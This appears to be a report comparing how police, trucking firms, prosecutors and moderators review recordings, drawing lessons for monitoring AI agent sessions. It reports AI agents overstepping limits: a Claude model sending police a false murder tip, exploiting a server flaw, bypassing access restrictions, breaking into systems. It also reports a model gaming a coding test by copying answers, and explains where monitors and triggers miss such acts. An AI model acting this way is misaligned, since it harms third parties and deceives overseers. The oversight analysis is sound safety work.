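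Police solved 55.7% of robberies in which footage was useful and 8.9% of other robberies. A robbery counted as solved if police had enough evidence to send a suspect to court. Ashby warns that this doesn't prove the footage caused the higher rate. Supervisors also filled in the form after they knew how the case had ended, so they may have been more likely to call footage useful if the case was solved.

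Officers were more likely to have footage of serious crimes than of minor ones, but the footage of serious crimes was no more likely to be useful, so officers may be neglecting good evidence in minor cases. Ashby also cites a small study of two violent areas of Stockholm, where investigators requested recordings in only 20% of the cases that had them available.

### When nobody knows the time

Ashby also used the railway data to test how much it matters to know when a crime happened. In 54% of cases, police could place the crime within ten minutes, but in 27% the window was longer than an hour. Footage was less likely to be available or useful as the window grew. Ashby estimates that if the window grows from six minutes (the median) to 24 hours and nothing else changes, the odds of having footage fall by about 38%, and the odds that available footage is useful fall by about 42%.

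Ashby suggests that officers may not bother to collect recordings if the window is very long, and gives the example of a bag stolen from a car that its owner left for a week. The amount of footage could also explain why recordings of car and bicycle thefts were often available but less often useful. But bisection works best for these crimes. If the camera shows a broken window or an empty bicycle stand, an officer can find the right minute in a week of footage with 14 looks. Some officers may therefore have skipped a manageable search because it looked impossible. Bisection can't help if the thief left the car looking untouched, and even a clip of the right minute may not show the thief's face.

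Footage can answer a question without showing the incident. For example, investigators can identify a thief from footage of a station exit even if no camera recorded the theft. *How do police use CCTV footage in criminal investigations?*, an Australian study, found that two-thirds of investigators received footage of a suspect, while only one-third received footage of the incident.

Recorded footage also seems to be more useful to police than live monitoring. Ashby describes a consultants' report for Dyfed-Powys Police in Wales that found cameras valuable for solving crimes, but recommended ending live monitoring because it neither prevented crime nor improved the first response. The evidence for the value of recordings was the opinions of investigators and prosecutors, so this isn't a rigorous comparison.

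Railways are unusually well suited to searching footage because industry guidance recommends that cameras cover at least 90% of areas such as platforms and ticket halls. A company that records every agent session could match or exceed that coverage. Its greater problem may be that agent mistakes often resemble fraud more than robbery. For example, a video of an agent filling in a form doesn't show whether what it typed was true. Useful footage made no significant difference to whether police solved frauds, which Ashby suggests may be because the offender's intentions matter more than any physical action.

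### Anthropic's search for unintended actions

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

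ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs.

ABC News gives no reason for the delay, but the police didn't know they were the victim, so they didn't raise the alarm or give anyone a question to answer, as a robbery victim would. Their system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective who might have complained. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, notes that the model had left no name or contact details. A detective who did read the tip would therefore have struggled to trace it. A check for broken instructions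 might also have passed the session, because Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other sessions, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

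Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives more detail about how the company searched for an earlier and more serious set of incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company knew what it was looking for, and it searched written transcripts rather than video. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents.

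That scan used an AI agent to search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. The question was a good one, but the search didn't cover all the transcripts that could help answer it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to review them. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

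Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip. The result and the discovery don't conflict, because Anthropic considers the tip and the other October cases much less serious than the break-ins. Even a very large search for one kind of incident can miss another. If the Philadelphia session was among the 481 million, Claude could have read it, found no break-in and moved on.

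Searching is therefore better for explaining a known incident, or finding others like it, than for discovering a new kind. Now that Anthropic knows about the tip, it can search for other sessions that submitted forms to public authorities and review them closely. Stan, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. But the wording of the search still matters. A search limited to .gov addresses would miss the Philadelphia tip, because the police department's site for unsolved murders has a .com address.

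## Letting automatic triggers choose what people watch

A trigger is a rule or model that checks every recording and selects clips or sessions for a person to watch, so a review can begin before anyone reports a problem or knows enough to search for one. Trucking companies have used triggers with dashcams since the 2000s. Watching the selected clips seems to improve driving if someone acts on what they show, but it reveals little about bad driving that never sets off the trigger.

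### From hard braking to a coaching session

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) describes a typical system, sold by DriveCam. A recorder behind the windscreen films the road and the driver's face. When its sensors register 0.5 g or more (half the acceleration of gravity), usually because the driver has braked or swerved hard, the recorder saves 12 seconds of video, 8 from before the trigger and 4 from after.

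The recorder sends the clip to the vendor, where a trained analyst discards it if something harmless, such as a pothole, triggered it. Otherwise the analyst notes what the driver did wrong, and software converts the notes into a score. The clip reaches the trucking company's safety manager within a day or two. The manager decides whether to review it with the driver, which the industry calls coaching.

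Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech tested this system at two companies, one long-haul and one local, with 50 trucks each. For four weeks the recorders saved clips that managers could not see. For the next 13 weeks, a light flashed in the cab whenever the recorder saved a clip, and managers could coach drivers. The rate of events that analysts judged valid fell 38% at the long-haul company, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles, and 52% at the local one, from 4.0 to 1.9.

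The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The study had no control group, so something else that changed during the 17 weeks could explain part of the fall. Hickman and Hanowski report both falls as statistically significant, but their p-values match one-sided tests, which look only for a decrease. Two-sided tests, which are more common, would give p-values of about 0.10 and 0.07.

At the local company, the whole fall came from events in which a driver wasn't wearing a seat belt. These made up 49 of 65 events in the first four weeks, compared with 31 of 117 in the next 13 weeks. The rate of all other events rose from about 1.0 to 1.4 per 10,000 miles. Managers sent reminders, so drivers may have started wearing their belts. But in 2 clips from the first period and 276 from the second, drivers had blocked the camera that would have shown an unfastened belt. Hickman and Hanowski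 concede that this casts some doubt on the result.

Recordings of agent sessions can have gaps, even though an agent cannot put tape over a lens. For example, Warp discards the video when someone cancels a session. It would be sensible for a missing or incomplete recording to trigger a human review.

### Separating the trigger from the coaching

Hickman and Hanowski also tried to find out whether coaching had caused the fall in events. At the long-haul company, events fell by 42% among the 13 drivers who had watched a clip with their manager and by 34% among the other 23. Only the 42% fall was statistically significant, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration report presents this as evidence for coaching with video. But the two figures are close, and a significant result in one group and not the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

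Severe events among the 13 coached drivers fell by 75.5%, but this drop was not significant either. A vice president of Lytx, the vendor, nevertheless cited the figure in the trade publication Heavy Duty Trucking as a finding of the research.

A later study, *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016), separated the two effects better. It followed 315 vehicles at 20 sites belonging to a delivery company and an oil and gas services company. Some sites were controls. At the others, drivers had warning lights alone during one period and lights plus coaching during another. The main measure was whether a clip showed seriously risky driving, such as texting.

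With lights and coaching, the odds of seriously risky driving fell by about half relative to the change in the control group (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82). With lights alone, the odds ratio was 0.86, and the interval of 0.51 to 1.43 is consistent with anything from a large benefit to some harm. Coaching plus lights also did significantly better than lights alone, so most of the benefit probably came from a manager showing drivers what they had done. Driving at the coached sites was still better than at the control sites after the coaching stopped.

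Agents have no direct equivalent of coaching. Telling an agent about a mistake may help in that session, but the agent will probably repeat it in the next one unless someone changes its instructions, permissions or training. A review team that only collects flags is in roughly the same position as the drivers who had only lights.

Triggers can also change behaviour in an unhelpful way. Bell and colleagues note that drivers learn to "drive softer", which avoids hard braking but doesn't stop them using a phone. The vendor normally adjusts the trigger's sensitivity to keep a steady supply of clips for managers to review, so the number of clips no longer shows whether driving is improving. A team monitoring AI agents will have the same problem if it keeps adjusting its trigger to suit the reviewers' workload.

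For their own analysis, Bell and colleagues left a second, more sensitive trigger unchanged throughout the study and randomly selected one of its clips per vehicle per day. Even this sample contained only clips recorded when the trigger went off, so a driver who texted while driving smoothly would never have appeared in it. Newer dashcams can run software that looks for a phone in the driver's hand, which should catch some of these drivers but can also produce false alarms.

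### False triggers and missed events

Something blocked the view in 16% of the 73,099 clips in that study. Of the 59,718 usable clips, 55% showed no risky driving. Almost half therefore contained something to report, which is fairly good for the people watching, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Much of it may be trivial, though. According to Truck Drivers US's *How effective are in cab monitoring and coaching systems*, about 95% of the events in a later Virginia Tech trial had low severity.

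Studies that try to find every dangerous moment get far more false triggers. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (Sudweeks, 2015) examined the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving continuously. About 20 triggers went off more than 120,000 times in total, but analysts judged only about 11,500 of these activations valid. The valid activations corresponded to 9,123 events, including 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. The three most productive triggers differed greatly in how much footage they led analysts to review needlessly.

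| Trigger | False triggers per valid one | Share of all events found by this trigger alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking or acceleration | 2 | 16% |
| Closing fast on the vehicle ahead | 5 | 33% |
| Sudden steering | 51 | 17% |

Dropping the steering trigger would have removed nearly two-thirds of the false triggers, but also about one event in six. A single car had produced about 65,000 of the roughly 85,000 steering triggers, and Sudweeks thinks such excessive numbers probably indicate faulty equipment or data. If nearly all of that car's triggers were false, the ratio of false steering triggers to events for the other cars was about 12 to 1, compared with 51 to 1 for all cars. So when a trigger produces too many false alarms, checking whether most of them come from one agent or one website is a better first step than changing the threshold for everything.

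Sudweeks also built a filter that used the shape of each steering movement to try to discard false triggers. It removed 42% of them and kept 81% of near-crashes and 92% of crashes, though the data contained only five crashes. In a set with 10,330 false triggers and 51 near-crashes, those rates would spare reviewers about 4,300 clips and lose about 10 near-crashes. A team willing to watch about 450 short clips to find one more near-crash would do better without the filter.

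A trigger's threshold can vary by setting. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) describes a larger study of about 3,400 drivers. Its general braking trigger required 0.65 g, but 0.3 g was enough on a freeway. An agent trigger could likewise ignore deletions in a temporary folder and flag every deletion in a customer database.

### Hodoscope: finding what one group of agents does differently

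Hard braking is easy to measure, and so are some agent actions, such as opening a payroll file. It is harder to write a rule for misconduct that nobody has thought of. A team could ask an AI model to look for anything suspicious, but the model may not recognise the misconduct. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a coding test in which some agents looked up the correct answer in a project's history. Claude Opus 4.6 called this a routine step until the researchers showed it a report explaining the problem.

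Their software, released in April 2026, doesn't try to decide what is bad. It compares groups of runs, such as all the runs by one model, and shows a person what each group does unusually often. It first splits every run into single actions. A language model describes each action in general terms, without the details of the particular task, and the software places similar descriptions close together on a two-dimensional map. At each point on the map, it then calculates:

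difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

Areas with a positive difference appear in red. Suppose 2% of one agent's actions fall in a small area that contains only 0.1% of the other agents' actions. The area will stand out even though it holds few points, and a reviewer can click on a point to read what the agent did. The software can also produce a ranked list that gives priority to actions with a large difference that are far from those already listed, so the reviewer doesn't keep reading about the same behaviour.

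This led Zhong and colleagues to a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the designers have removed. A model called MiniMax-M2.5 was copying the original code from the project's history. When the maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 percentage points.

The researchers then counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first bad one. In three sets of runs, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 with Hodoscope's ranking, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. The saving in the first set was only five actions. Fixed rules decided which actions were bad, so the counts also assume that a reviewer would recognise a bad action on reading it. A person in a hurry might miss one such as looking through a project's history, which seems innocent, just as Claude did.

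Comparing groups can't reveal a shortcut that every group takes equally often. It is also unlikely to reveal a one-time action, such as the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, because a single action doesn't form a cluster. Hodoscope works on logged actions rather than video, so a team with session recordings could use it to choose which minute of which recording to watch.

### AI models that point to a mistake

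An AI model can also help once a team knows a run has failed. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that search the web to answer questions. The runs averaged 73 messages, and four researchers divided them up and marked the decisive mistake in each. To reduce the reading, an AI assistant first suggested where the mistake might be and why. A researcher then accepted, corrected or rejected the suggestion. This is sensible, but a plausible suggestion could stop the researcher from looking elsewhere, and only one person labelled each run.

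The software that Liang and colleagues built, also named SearchAuditor, automates more of the work. It examines a run in three ways:

- as a whole
- backwards from any requirement in the question that the agent failed to check
- forwards from the first step

Another AI call then compares the three reports with the evidence around each suspected mistake and chooses one. Using GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor picked the exact marked step in 45% of runs and a step within the acceptable range in 59%.

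A reviewer who watched only the moment SearchAuditor chose would therefore look in the wrong place about four times in ten. The real performance may be a little worse, because an AI assistant also helped produce the answers used for marking. The task was also easier than a trigger's, because every run was already known to have failed. SearchAuditor never had to decide whether a run contained a mistake, so the test gives no false alarm rate.

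More than half of the decisive mistakes came before the final third of the run. A 12-second dashcam clip can usually show why a driver braked, although some managers in Hickman and Hanowski's trial wanted longer clips. But a clip of an agent's last few steps may show only the wrong answer, so the reviewer needs access to the rest of the session.

### ReplayRCA: damage prevented and false alarms

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested AI models as live supervisors. In a benchmark released in October 2026, AI agents handled refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. Before each action that an agent could not undo, such as issuing a refund, a supervisor model was shown the run so far and the proposed action. It could allow the action or replace it, but could make only one replacement per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure, and the supervisor was not told which.

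To measure the damage prevented, Canale and Soulis continued each run five times from the supervisor's replacement and five times from the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates, minus 5 points for interrupting. For example, if four of five runs succeed with the replacement and one of five with the original, the supervisor scores 80 − 20 − 5 = 55 points. A supervisor that never steps in scores zero.

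| Supervisor model | Average net score (points) | Failing runs where it stepped in (of 62) | False alarms (of 25 good runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 59 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 62 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 61 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 62 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 62 | 3 |

All five models stepped in on nearly every failing run, but their replacements raised the success rate on those runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. They were much better at stopping a bad run than at fixing it. If a model only has to decide when to call a person, the ability to stop a bad run matters more.

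The false alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most sessions are good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are bad. A trigger with Claude Haiku 5.5's rates would flag about 98 of the bad sessions and 400 good ones, so about one flag in five would be right. A trigger with GPT-6 Luna's rates would flag all the bad sessions and about 3,200 good ones, so only 3% of flags would be right. Even Haiku's false-alarm rate is uncertain, because one false alarm in 25 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 20%. Canale and Soulis kept only runs that reliably failed or succeeded when repeated, and borderline runs would probably be harder to judge.

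A model that explains failures well isn't necessarily a good live supervisor. When GPT-6.1 Sol was shown a complete run and told that the run had failed, its replacement raised the success rate by 45 points. When it supervised the same failing runs live, the gain was only 31 points. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The three other models tested both ways showed no significant difference between the two conditions.

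### Random samples of what the trigger ignored

Reviewers who watch only flagged sessions can count the trigger's false alarms but not its misses. To estimate the misses, they also need to watch a random sample of recordings that includes unflagged sessions.

Suppose a trigger flags 500 of 10,000 sessions, and reviewers find that 40 of the 500 are bad. They then watch 300 of the 9,500 unflagged sessions, chosen at random, and find 2 bad ones. At that rate, about 63 of the unflagged sessions are bad, so the trigger caught 40 of about 103, or 39%. This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only 2 bad sessions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 227 missed sessions, so the trigger could have caught anywhere from 15% to 84% of the bad sessions.

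The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad session they watch. If they miss the same share in both groups, the 39% estimate doesn't change. But they will probably miss a larger share in the random sample, because bad sessions are rarer there, and this would make the trigger look better than it is. Mixing flagged and random sessions in one queue, without telling reviewers which are which, should reduce the problem.

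The SHRP 2 study that Hankey and colleagues describe combined triggers with a random sample. The researchers used triggers and other methods, such as drivers' own reports, to find 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in 5.5 million trip files. They also selected 20,000 stretches of driving at random, with at least one from every driver and more from people who drove more.

The sample was meant to show what normal driving looks like. Drivers often check their mirrors shortly before a crash, for example, but they also check them the rest of the time, so someone who watched only crashes might wrongly blame the mirror checks. The triggers evidently missed some crashes and near-crashes, which analysts found only because they happened to be watching the footage for another reason.

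Random sampling was possible because SHRP 2 kept recordings of whole trips. The trucking companies' recorders saved only the seconds around each trigger, so nobody could check the rest. A team reviewing agents should therefore keep complete recordings at least until it has drawn and watched its audit sample. Complete recordings also let the team test a new trigger on old sessions.

An audit sample is a poor way to find very rare events. If an agent sends the police a false tip in one session in a million, a sample of 300 sessions will almost certainly miss it. A team can improve its chances of finding such events by sampling more heavily from agents that can send messages, make payments or delete data, but it then needs to correct for this when estimating the overall rate. It should still sample a few sessions from every other kind of agent, as SHRP 2 did with drivers, because it may be wrong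 about which agents are dangerous.

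## Body-worn camera footage in criminal cases

Police body cameras keep a much fuller record than a dashcam that saves 12 seconds at a time. Lawyers in US criminal cases have strong reasons to watch the footage. Prosecutors have to examine it and hand it over, and a defence lawyer who ignores it may miss evidence that would clear a client. Even so, lawyers leave some of it unwatched because they don't have time, and police supervisors seem to watch very little.

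### Nine hours of video from one arrest

If six officers attend an arrest and each officer's camera records for 90 minutes, the police have nine hours of video. Much of it shows the same thing from different positions, and the camera's position can itself affect how a viewer judges an event. But nobody can safely watch only one of the recordings, because one officer may have been questioning a neighbour while another searched a car.

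The Virginia Compensation Board's *Workgroup Study of the Impact of Body Worn Cameras on Workload* (2018) explains that prosecutors used to receive a one-page police report of an incident. It also describes a study of Baltimore County, Maryland, where prosecutors received 115,102 videos of 32,528 incidents in six months, or about 3.5 videos per incident. The videos ran to 18,678 hours, but only 6,701 of those hours concerned incidents that became cases for the prosecutors, so lawyers had little reason to watch the other roughly 12,000 hours.

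The police can't simply delete a recording that may be evidence. *Discovery Reform in New York* (Rodriguez, 2025) explains that New York officers must copy any recording connected with a prosecution and tell prosecutors in writing that it exists. Prosecutors must then make sure someone preserves it.

A judge and the state bar's ethics counsel advised the Virginia working group that a prosecutor must examine all footage connected with a case, partly because the footage might help the defendant. Other staff can log the files but can't examine them on the prosecutor's behalf. Someone may also have to remove private details, such as medical information or images of children, which can take 1.5 to 4 times the length of the video. Editing all nine hours would take 13.5 to 36 hours, although most videos presumably need editing only in places.

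### How much footage lawyers watch

Wisconsin public defenders counted the video they received in 1,045 cases between December 2019 and August 2020. The average case had 12 videos totalling 3.8 hours, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Public Defender Video Evidence Server Storage and Workload Staffing*. Felonies averaged 4.4 hours and misdemeanours 3.1.

The best evidence on how long lawyers spend watching footage comes from the Virginia Compensation Board's *Comprehensive Review and Time Study of Assistant Commonwealth's Attorney Workload* (2023). For 13 weeks in 2022, 95% of Virginia's prosecutors logged their working time. The table shows how long they spent on recordings of all kinds, including dashcam and phone video, in cases against adults.

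| Type of case | Minutes reviewing recordings, per case | Share of all time on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and manslaughter | 618 | 5% |
| Felony domestic violence | 212 | 8% |
| Felony driving under the influence | 136 | 11% |
| Misdemeanour driving under the influence | 48 | 17% |
| Misdemeanour domestic violence | 29 | 8% |
| Other misdemeanours | 10 | 7% |

Defence lawyers in Wisconsin received more than three hours of video in the average misdemeanour case, while prosecutors in Virginia spent less than 50 minutes on recordings even in drink-driving misdemeanours. The comparison is rough because some Virginia police had no body cameras, which lowers the averages there, and Wisconsin may have counted only cases with video. But the gap is so large that prosecutors are probably skipping or fast-forwarding through much of the footage. In a survey for the Virginia study, prosecutors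 listed reviewing recordings among the tasks they lacked time for.

Virginia's prosecutors also spent 4.3% of their working time, or about 20 minutes of an eight-hour day, playing recordings while doing something else, such as drafting a motion. The study didn't test what they noticed, but the experiments on inattentional blindness give little reason to be confident that they caught what mattered. A system that logs only whether someone played a file would count all of that time as review.

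Prosecutors in Henrico County, Virginia, have no direct access to the police archive and request footage case by case. In the 2018 study, they requested an average of 2,006 hours a year for 2,191 cases, or 55 minutes per case. Shannon Taylor, the county's chief prosecutor, said her office had to prioritise the footage that defence lawyers asked for. Nobody had counted how much footage the police held, so there is no way to calculate what share the prosecutors watched.

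### One prosecutor for every 75 cameras

Virginia's *Budget Bill* (2026) requires a city or county whose officers wear body cameras to pay for one entry-level prosecutor for the first 75 cameras and another for every 75 after that. The city or county can use a different formula if its chief prosecutor agrees.

The ratio of one person for every 75 cameras was a compromise. Virginia Beach's chief prosecutor had estimated that cameras on every officer would have produced 14,000 hours of footage in 2014. At 2,000 working hours per person, seven people would have needed a year to watch it, or about one person for every 50 cameras. The ratio people cited most often elsewhere was one per 100. A Virginia prosecutor traced it to an estimate by the city prosecutor's office in Phoenix, Arizona, which was by then considering a ratio closer to one per 75. The Virginia working group agreed that it had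 too little data for a permanent standard, and recommended one per 75 as a minimum where local governments and prosecutors couldn't agree.

Figures from Hanover County suggest that one prosecutor per 75 cameras is too few to watch everything. The county sheriff's office expected its 150 cameras to produce 5,371 hours of footage a year, or about 2,700 hours for every 75 cameras. According to the later time study, an assistant prosecutor has about 1,440 hours a year for casework after leave, training and other duties. A prosecutor who spent all those hours watching footage at normal speed would get through just over half of it. Two-thirds of the county's expected charges were for traffic offences, so much of this footage may need little attention, but prosecutors are still supposed to examine it.

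Public defenders have a similar shortage. Wisconsin's public defender agency estimated that it needed the equivalent of 90.8 full-time staff just to download and review video, but the budget bill before the legislature provided only 10.

The National Public Defense Workload Study (2023) recommends that defenders spend an average of 35 hours on a felony and 22.3 on a misdemeanour. The ABA Journal compares this with 13.9 and 5.2 hours under guidelines from 1973, and quotes a press release that attributes the increase partly to body cameras, along with phones, social media and surveillance cameras. The increase therefore doesn't show how much work body cameras alone have added. But in a misdemeanour with nine hours of video, watching all of it once would take 40% of the newly recommended time and far more than the 5.2 hours the old guidelines allowed for the whole case.

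The shortage of time can delay cases. The Associated Press (2019) reported that defence lawyers in Virginia were asking courts for more time to review video, and that the workload was causing some public defender offices to lose lawyers faster than usual. The footage can also be distressing. Kimpel argues in *Violent Videos* that reviewing so much of it increases burnout and secondary trauma among defence lawyers.

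### New York's disclosure deadlines

Before 2020, New York prosecutors had to disclose evidence only after a written request, and could hold some of it back until the trial began. Now they must hand it over automatically, within 20 days after the defendant's first court appearance if the defendant is in custody and within 35 days otherwise. They get another 30 days if there is a great deal of material or if they have tried and failed to obtain something, such as body-camera footage. If recordings exceed ten hours, prosecutors may disclose only what they plan to use and list the rest. The nine hours in the example fall just below that limit.

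Prosecutors then file a certificate stating that they have complied. Without a valid certificate they are not ready for trial, and they have a limited time to become ready, such as 90 days for the most serious class of misdemeanour. If a judge invalidates the certificate after that time has run out, the court must dismiss the case (City & State New York, 2025).

Amendments that took effect in August 2025 made this less likely. A judge must now consider the prosecutor's efforts as a whole, including the volume of evidence and whether the missing material mattered. The judge can invalidate the certificate only if the prosecutor failed to act in good faith and with due diligence. The defence generally has 35 days to challenge a certificate, although the New York State Bar Association's *Discovery Law amendments* (2025) notes an exception if the defence could not have known that something was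 missing. A defence lawyer may therefore have about five weeks to review nine hours of video and identify any missing material.

*People v Guevarez* (Goodwin, 2026), a Bronx judge's ruling, describes how this can happen. Prosecutors charged a man after a bakery worker accused him of breaking a glass door. They declared themselves ready for trial after 57 days and disclosed five body-camera videos. The defence lawyer pointed out that video of the arrest showed many other officers in the police station with their cameras on. He also asked for footage from the bakery. The prosecutor replied that none existed because no officers had gone there, although the prosecution's own case summary mentioned officers arriving there.

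The prosecutor had shared the videos tagged with the arrest number, but police had not tagged every video properly. Prosecutors eventually disclosed at least 15 more, and the judge thought at least six might still be missing. According to the defence, footage from the station showed a relative telling officers that the bakery worker had pulled a knife. Goodwin ruled that untagged police footage still counted as in the prosecution's possession. He found that prosecutors had not shown due diligence even under the amended law, and dismissed the case in January 2026 because the 90 days had passed.

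Dismissals on these grounds are concentrated in New York City. Newsday reports that the speedy-trial law accounted for 27% of dismissals in the city in 2024, compared with less than 2% in the rest of the state. Rodriguez writes that the disclosure reform increased dismissals of misdemeanours in the city, but had no detectable effect on indicted felony cases there or on most cases upstate. These figures predate the amendments and cover all kinds of evidence, so we can't tell from them how many cases failed because of video. But the same law applies across the state, so the difference suggests that much of the problem comes from how the city's police and prosecutors handle evidence.

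### Transcription software

Lawyers can usually read a transcript faster than they can listen to the conversation, and they can search it for a name. In 2021 Colin Stolle, Virginia Beach's chief prosecutor, said his office had successfully tested transcription software from Axon, a body-camera maker, and estimated that it saved 30% of viewing time, according to the Virginia Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security's *Workgroup Study of the Workload Impact of Body Worn Cameras* (2021). At that rate, the nine hours would take about six hours and 20 minutes. The software cost around $75,000.

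This is a customer's estimate, and it doesn't show whether lawyers who relied on transcripts missed more. The evidence for another product is weaker. JusticeText, which sells transcription software, claims "better outcomes for her clients" in the headline of a case study about an investigator at Minnesota's public defence board, but provides no data to support the claim.

A fair test would give two groups of lawyers the same footage, in which researchers had already identified the important moments, and give only one group a transcript. Some of those moments should be silent, because a transcript won't show an officer putting something in a pocket. Someone who reads only an agent's trace could similarly miss a warning on the screen if the trace records only the agent's click.

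### How much police supervisors review

Cities bought body cameras partly to hold officers to account, which requires someone other than the lawyers to watch the footage. In Austin, Texas, auditors examined 151 videos from a six-month period in 2018 and 2019. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *Austin Police Department Body-Worn Cameras* (2019) found that 99% of them had sound throughout. But Austin Monitor's *City audit says Austin police could be better about keeping track of body camera footage* (2019) reported that a supervisor had watched only one of the 151. Given the sample size, the share of all videos watched by a supervisor could be as high as about 4%. Patrol supervisors had told the department's leaders that their quarterly reviews were "redundant".

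Figures from St. Paul, Minnesota, are similar. Government Technology's *St. Paul, Minn., Publishes Findings from Review of First Few Months* reports that officers recorded 87,544 videos lasting 19,781 hours. Supervisors and investigators reviewed parts of 2,477 videos, or 2.8% of the total number.

The way supervisors choose videos also matters, because complaints won't lead them to misconduct that nobody reported. The St. Paul reviews were part of people's daily duties, so the 2,477 videos are unlikely to be typical of the rest. A random sample would be more informative and need not be large. The average St. Paul video lasted 13.6 minutes, so 300 would take about 68 hours to watch. If none contained a serious problem, and the reviewers would have noticed one, the true rate would probably be below 1%.

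The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Chicago Police Department's Random Reviews of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2019) examined the department's programme for checking footage. When the Chicago Office of Inspector General (2021) followed up almost two years later, the department was still preparing a revised order for its camera programme. In Minneapolis, an audit recommended that supervisors do a better job of reviewing footage, according to CBS News' *Audit Reveals How Mpls. Police Are Using Body Cameras*.

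### Recorded sessions and reviewed sessions

A company could truthfully say that it records everything its agents do even if its staff watch as little of the footage as supervisors did in Austin. Saved recordings are valuable if someone later reports a problem, but the company shouldn't count a session as checked just because it was saved. It should report separately how many sessions it saved, how many reviewers opened, and how many they watched in full. The player could also log which parts a reviewer played, at what speed, and whether the video was in the front window.

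The company also needs to know which recordings belong to the same task. Six agents that each spend 90 minutes on a task leave nine hours of video, just as six officers do. If the software labels one agent's session with the wrong task, a reviewer could watch everything under the right label and still miss the session that matters, as the Bronx prosecutor did. Each task should have a list of the agents that took part, so that someone can check it against the recordings before the review begins.

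In the Bronx, the missing videos came to light because a defence lawyer kept asking for them on a client's behalf. When an agent makes a mistake, there may be no one with a similar reason to press for the recordings, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A lawyer's persistence also wouldn't help if the recordings had already been deleted. The defence first asked about the missing footage more than three months after the arrest, while Microsoft's default setting deletes its agents' session logs after seven days.

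## Video content moderation under quotas

Lawyers who are short of time leave footage unwatched, whereas social media platforms try to get through the whole queue by spending very little time on each post. Former TikTok moderators allege they had 25 seconds per video. Platforms check a sample of moderators' decisions and often describe the results as "accuracy", but moderators can make many mistakes even when the score is high.

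### From automatic flag to audit

Software checks posts first and removes many without human review. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. Posts that the software can't settle, or that users report, may go into a queue for human moderators. A moderator compares each post with the platform's written policy and removes it or leaves it up. If the user appeals, the platform reviews the post again.

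Facebook stated in *Hard Questions* (2018) that it audited a sample of moderators' decisions every week and regularly audited the auditors too. It wanted any two people reviewing the same post to always make the same decision.

A team reviewing AI agents could easily end up with the same system. A trigger would select the sessions, a reviewer would compare each one with a list of rules, and a colleague would re-check a few.

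### Time limits and accuracy targets

The most specific figures on pace come from lawsuits, so they are allegations. Candie Frazier, a moderator, sued TikTok in December 2021. According to Courthouse News, she alleged in her complaint that moderators could spend no more than 25 seconds on a video and watched three to ten at once. BNN Bloomberg (2021) adds that they allegedly watched hundreds of videos in a 12-hour shift, with an hour for lunch and two 15-minute breaks.

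Two other moderators, Young and Velez, also alleged a 25-second limit when they sued in 2022. According to Michigan Public (2022), they claimed that TikTok expected more than 80% accuracy and tied pay to performance. TikTok declined to comment on the suit.

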